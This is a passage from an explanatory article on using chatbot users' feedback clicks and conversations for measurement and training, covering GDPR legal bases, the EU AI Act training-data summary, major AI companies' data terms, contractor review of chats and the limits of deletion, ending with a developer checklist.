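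Some harm appears too late for the loop to detect. A tax authority may take a year to question a return, long after a two-week A/B test has ended. The team could contact a few hundred willing users after the filing deadline and ask whether they had to correct anything on their returns. Anthropic proposes similar follow-up interviews, because transcripts don't show whether people acted on Claude's guidance.

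Changes in who uses the product can look like changes in the model. If long-standing users click thumbs-down on 0.26% of tax answers and newcomers on 0.66%, the overall rate is 0.30% when newcomers ask 10% of the questions. When tax season raises their share to 40%, the rate reaches 0.42%, the same rise that began the investigation, even though the model has no new fault. Comparing rates within each group would reveal this. A change in users also makes old tests less relevant, since the 500 tax prompts reflect what people were asking when the team wrote them. New users may ask about situations the test doesn't cover, and the model could answer those questions badly while its test score stays the same.

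## Permission to train on what users say and do

In the tax example, the team counted thumbs-downs, read users' conversations, and used some of their prompts for training. A user who accepts the counting hasn't necessarily agreed to have their conversations read or their prompts used for training.

Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings takes very little data. The team can store each rating with the topic and model version, and drop the text of the conversation. If a user asks the team to delete their rating, the weekly total falls from 840 to 839. Training needs the conversation itself, which strangers often read first. It also changes the answers that everyone else gets, and is very hard to undo. Users would not learn this about training from a notice that the company "measures how people use the product".

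### Purpose and legal basis in EU law

The EU's main data protection law is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Under its rule of purpose limitation, a company must collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and can't later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. A company that wants to use the data for a new purpose without asking for consent has to weigh at least five factors. Suppose the tax team had told users only that it collects usage statistics:

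| Factor | Training on the tax conversations |
|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Both aim at better answers, but only training changes the model |
| Context, including the user's relationship with the company | The user came for help with a tax return |
| Nature of the data | Income, debts and sometimes medical expenses |
| Possible consequences | A stranger reads the conversation, or the model repeats a detail from it |
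| Safeguards | Masked names and limited access would help |

That is a weak case for compatibility. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, expressed a similar doubt about Facebook and Instagram posts. Its *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* calls AI training a substantial shift from the social purpose for which people shared them. Chatbot conversations are closer in purpose to chatbot training than social media posts are, but they are also more private.

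The company also needs a legal basis for each use. The GDPR lists six, including contract and consent. A contract with the user can cover answering their question. Consent covers only the specific purposes the user agreed to, so consent to measurement doesn't extend to training. The company must clearly separate its request for consent from other matters and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

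The third basis, legitimate interests, doesn't require consent. France's regulator expects most AI developers to rely on it, according to CNIL's *AI how-to sheets*, and CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* includes improving a product among the interests that could qualify. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how national regulators, who together make up the European Data Protection Board, should test such a claim:

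1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The company must need the data, with no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. If prompts written by specialists would correct the tax fault equally well, the team would struggle to justify using real conversations.
3. The users' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest.

Users also have a right to object. The third step depends heavily on what users could reasonably expect, and the EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish that. It also suggests asking whether a company uses a person's data only to adapt their own service or to change the service for all customers. In a 2023 case about Meta that the opinion cites, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' interests,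 given the scale of Meta's processing and that users couldn't reasonably expect it.

The GDPR prohibits processing data about people's health, religion, political opinions or sex life unless an exception applies in addition to the usual legal basis. Explicit consent is one such exception, but a company's legitimate interests are not. People discuss all these subjects with chatbots, so a developer who relies on legitimate interests should try to remove such conversations before training.

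### What developers must publish about user data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, covering fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. Its section on user data has two yes-or-no questions: whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the AI model, such as prompts, and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as email or social media. The provider then describes in general terms which services the data came from.

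The form has another section for datasets that the provider paid people to label, so it roughly separates production signals from preference labels. OpenAI's Project Lily, in which contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT prompts, involves both.

The answers reveal little. Providers don't have to disclose the mix of sources, so a "yes" could mean that user data played a tiny or a large part in training. The form has no questions about whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were used as rewards, or what users had agreed to. It also excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

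The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a faulty summary. But the European Commission says that a correct summary doesn't make the underlying use of data lawful.

### What the companies' terms allow

In 2024, Anthropic didn't train on customers' chats by default, though Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) noted an exception for people who clicked a thumbs button. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed this for personal accounts by asking each user to decide whether to allow training. If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

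The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers Google's assistant.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ordinary personal chats | If the user allows it | Unless the user opts out | While the "Keep activity" setting is on |
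| Chats normally kept out of training | Incognito chats | Temporary chats | Temporary chats |
| What the company may use after a user gives feedback | The whole conversation, kept for up to five years | The whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | The last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep activity" off |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | Work accounts may have different terms |

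The feedback row is the most surprising one for users, because clicking thumbs-down on a bad answer may submit the whole conversation for training even if they have switched training off. A Gemini user who has turned off "Keep activity" and complains about a recipe in the evening may also be sharing that morning's question about an illness. Anthropic displays a notice when someone gives feedback, which handles the problem better than a line in a privacy policy would.

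A user can also permit both measurement and training with a single click, though developers ought to separate these uses. Anthropic may use feedback to analyse how well its services work, study user behaviour and train models. When business customers choose to share data with OpenAI, it uses the data to identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform training.

On a business account, an employee can release the employer's text for training by rating a chat. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that clicking thumbs up or down may allow training on the chat, but that the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can disable the buttons.

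Google explains its legal bases for using data in Europe in unusual detail. It relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, and on legitimate interests both to improve models with chats and to produce usage metrics. It asks for consent to use audio and live recordings to improve its services. Measurement and training can therefore share a legal basis, but the company still has to justify each use.

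Meta's position is harder to establish. *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (Meta, 2025) announced that the company would train on adults' public posts in the EU and on people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, and offered a way to object to the use of public data. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), a May notice from Hamburg's regulator, said that users couldn't object to training on their chatbot conversations. But a July 2025 copy of Meta's objection form says that an objection covers those conversations too. Meta may have widened the form's scope between those dates, so the current wording is worth checking. Meta also has other uses for the data. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers prompts, answers and feedback given to the AI.

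### When strangers read the conversations

Many users probably imagine that only software processes their chats. In some of the prompts that Cox saw in Project Lily, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. The contractors' dashboard doesn't show usernames, but contractors sometimes see summaries of ChatGPT's memory, which can mention where the user may live. Even without a username, a small town, an unusual job and a recent divorce may be enough to identify someone.

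Before contractors see the conversations, OpenAI runs them through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references. Even a filter that caught 99% of identifying details would leave at least one in about 4,900 of every 100,000 conversations, assuming each conversation contained five and the filter's misses were independent. Contractors are supposed to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but they can do so only after reading it.

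It is also unclear how well OpenAI had informed its users. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells people that humans may read their chats, then pointed to a help page after publication. In December 2026, OpenAI's help pages said that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve models unless the user has opted out, and that the company logs all such access. That is a form of notice, though few people read help pages before discussing personal matters with a chatbot.

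A company that removes usernames from its data still has to notify users. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, which held that a company must inform people before passing on their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them. The ruling concerns what a company must tell people, so it doesn't make human review unlawful in itself.

Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots described more obvious exposure of personal data. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four of them. They said they saw real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos, and that unredacted personal data was more common than on similar projects for other companies. These interviews don't show how many conversations contained such data.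 Meta replied that it intentionally limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access certain personal information. Meta had already disclosed human review in *Privacy Matters* (2023).

Meta's exception addresses a real problem, since removing every personal detail would make labels on personalised answers less useful. For most tasks, though, raters don't need the real details. They can judge a tax answer just as well if the user's name and employer are invented, and the EDPB suggests substituting fake details.

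### What deletion can undo

Deleting a conversation before training is straightforward as long as the company can still find it. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted conversation for future training. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already separated from the account or must keep for security or legal reasons. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, because it has disconnected them from the account.

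Removing the link between a conversation and the user's account protects the user from curious contractors who rate it, but the company may then be unable to find the conversation if the user asks to have it deleted. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep people identifiable solely to comply with the law. A developer can reduce this conflict between privacy and deletion by labelling each conversation with a random code and storing the link to the account in a separate system that raters can't open. The developer can then keep the link until training begins. The EDPB recommends leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights.

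After training, deleting a conversation from the dataset doesn't change the model's weights. HmbBfDI says that current technology can't remove the influence of training data from a model, and that an objection affects only future training. A developer can still retrain without the data. Retraining is more practical for preference data than for pre-training text, because the developer can start from the model saved just before preference training and repeat only the later stages. It is harder for a company such as Cursor, which updates a model on user behaviour every few hours, because it would have to redo every update after the one that used the data. Filters that block the model from repeating a phone number can limit the harm, but the number may remain in the weights.

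Training a model on personal data does not automatically make that data anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the developer may keep using the model.

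### A developer's checklist

| | Before using conversations or clicks for training |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Write down the purpose and legal basis of measurement and of training separately. Check whether artificial or purpose-written prompts would do the job. |
| Notice | Say next to the thumbs button how much of the conversation a click sends, whether people may read it and whether a model may learn from it. |
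| Choice | Let users send feedback without allowing training. If they have opted out, don't treat a click as a change of mind. |
| Personal details | Mask names, contact details and account numbers. Remove sensitive conversations unless an exception applies. Have a small trained team check a sample for details that the filter missed. |
| Access | Show raters only the messages they need, and hide memory summaries unless the task is about personalisation. Log every access. |
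| Retention | Set separate periods for counts and for text. Delete the text when the project that needed it ends. |
| Deletion before training | Wait long enough for users to object, then remove their conversations from every copy, including those held by vendors. |
| Deletion after training | Record which model versions learned from each conversation, and exclude deleted ones from the next run. Tell users plainly that existing models may still reflect what they wrote. |
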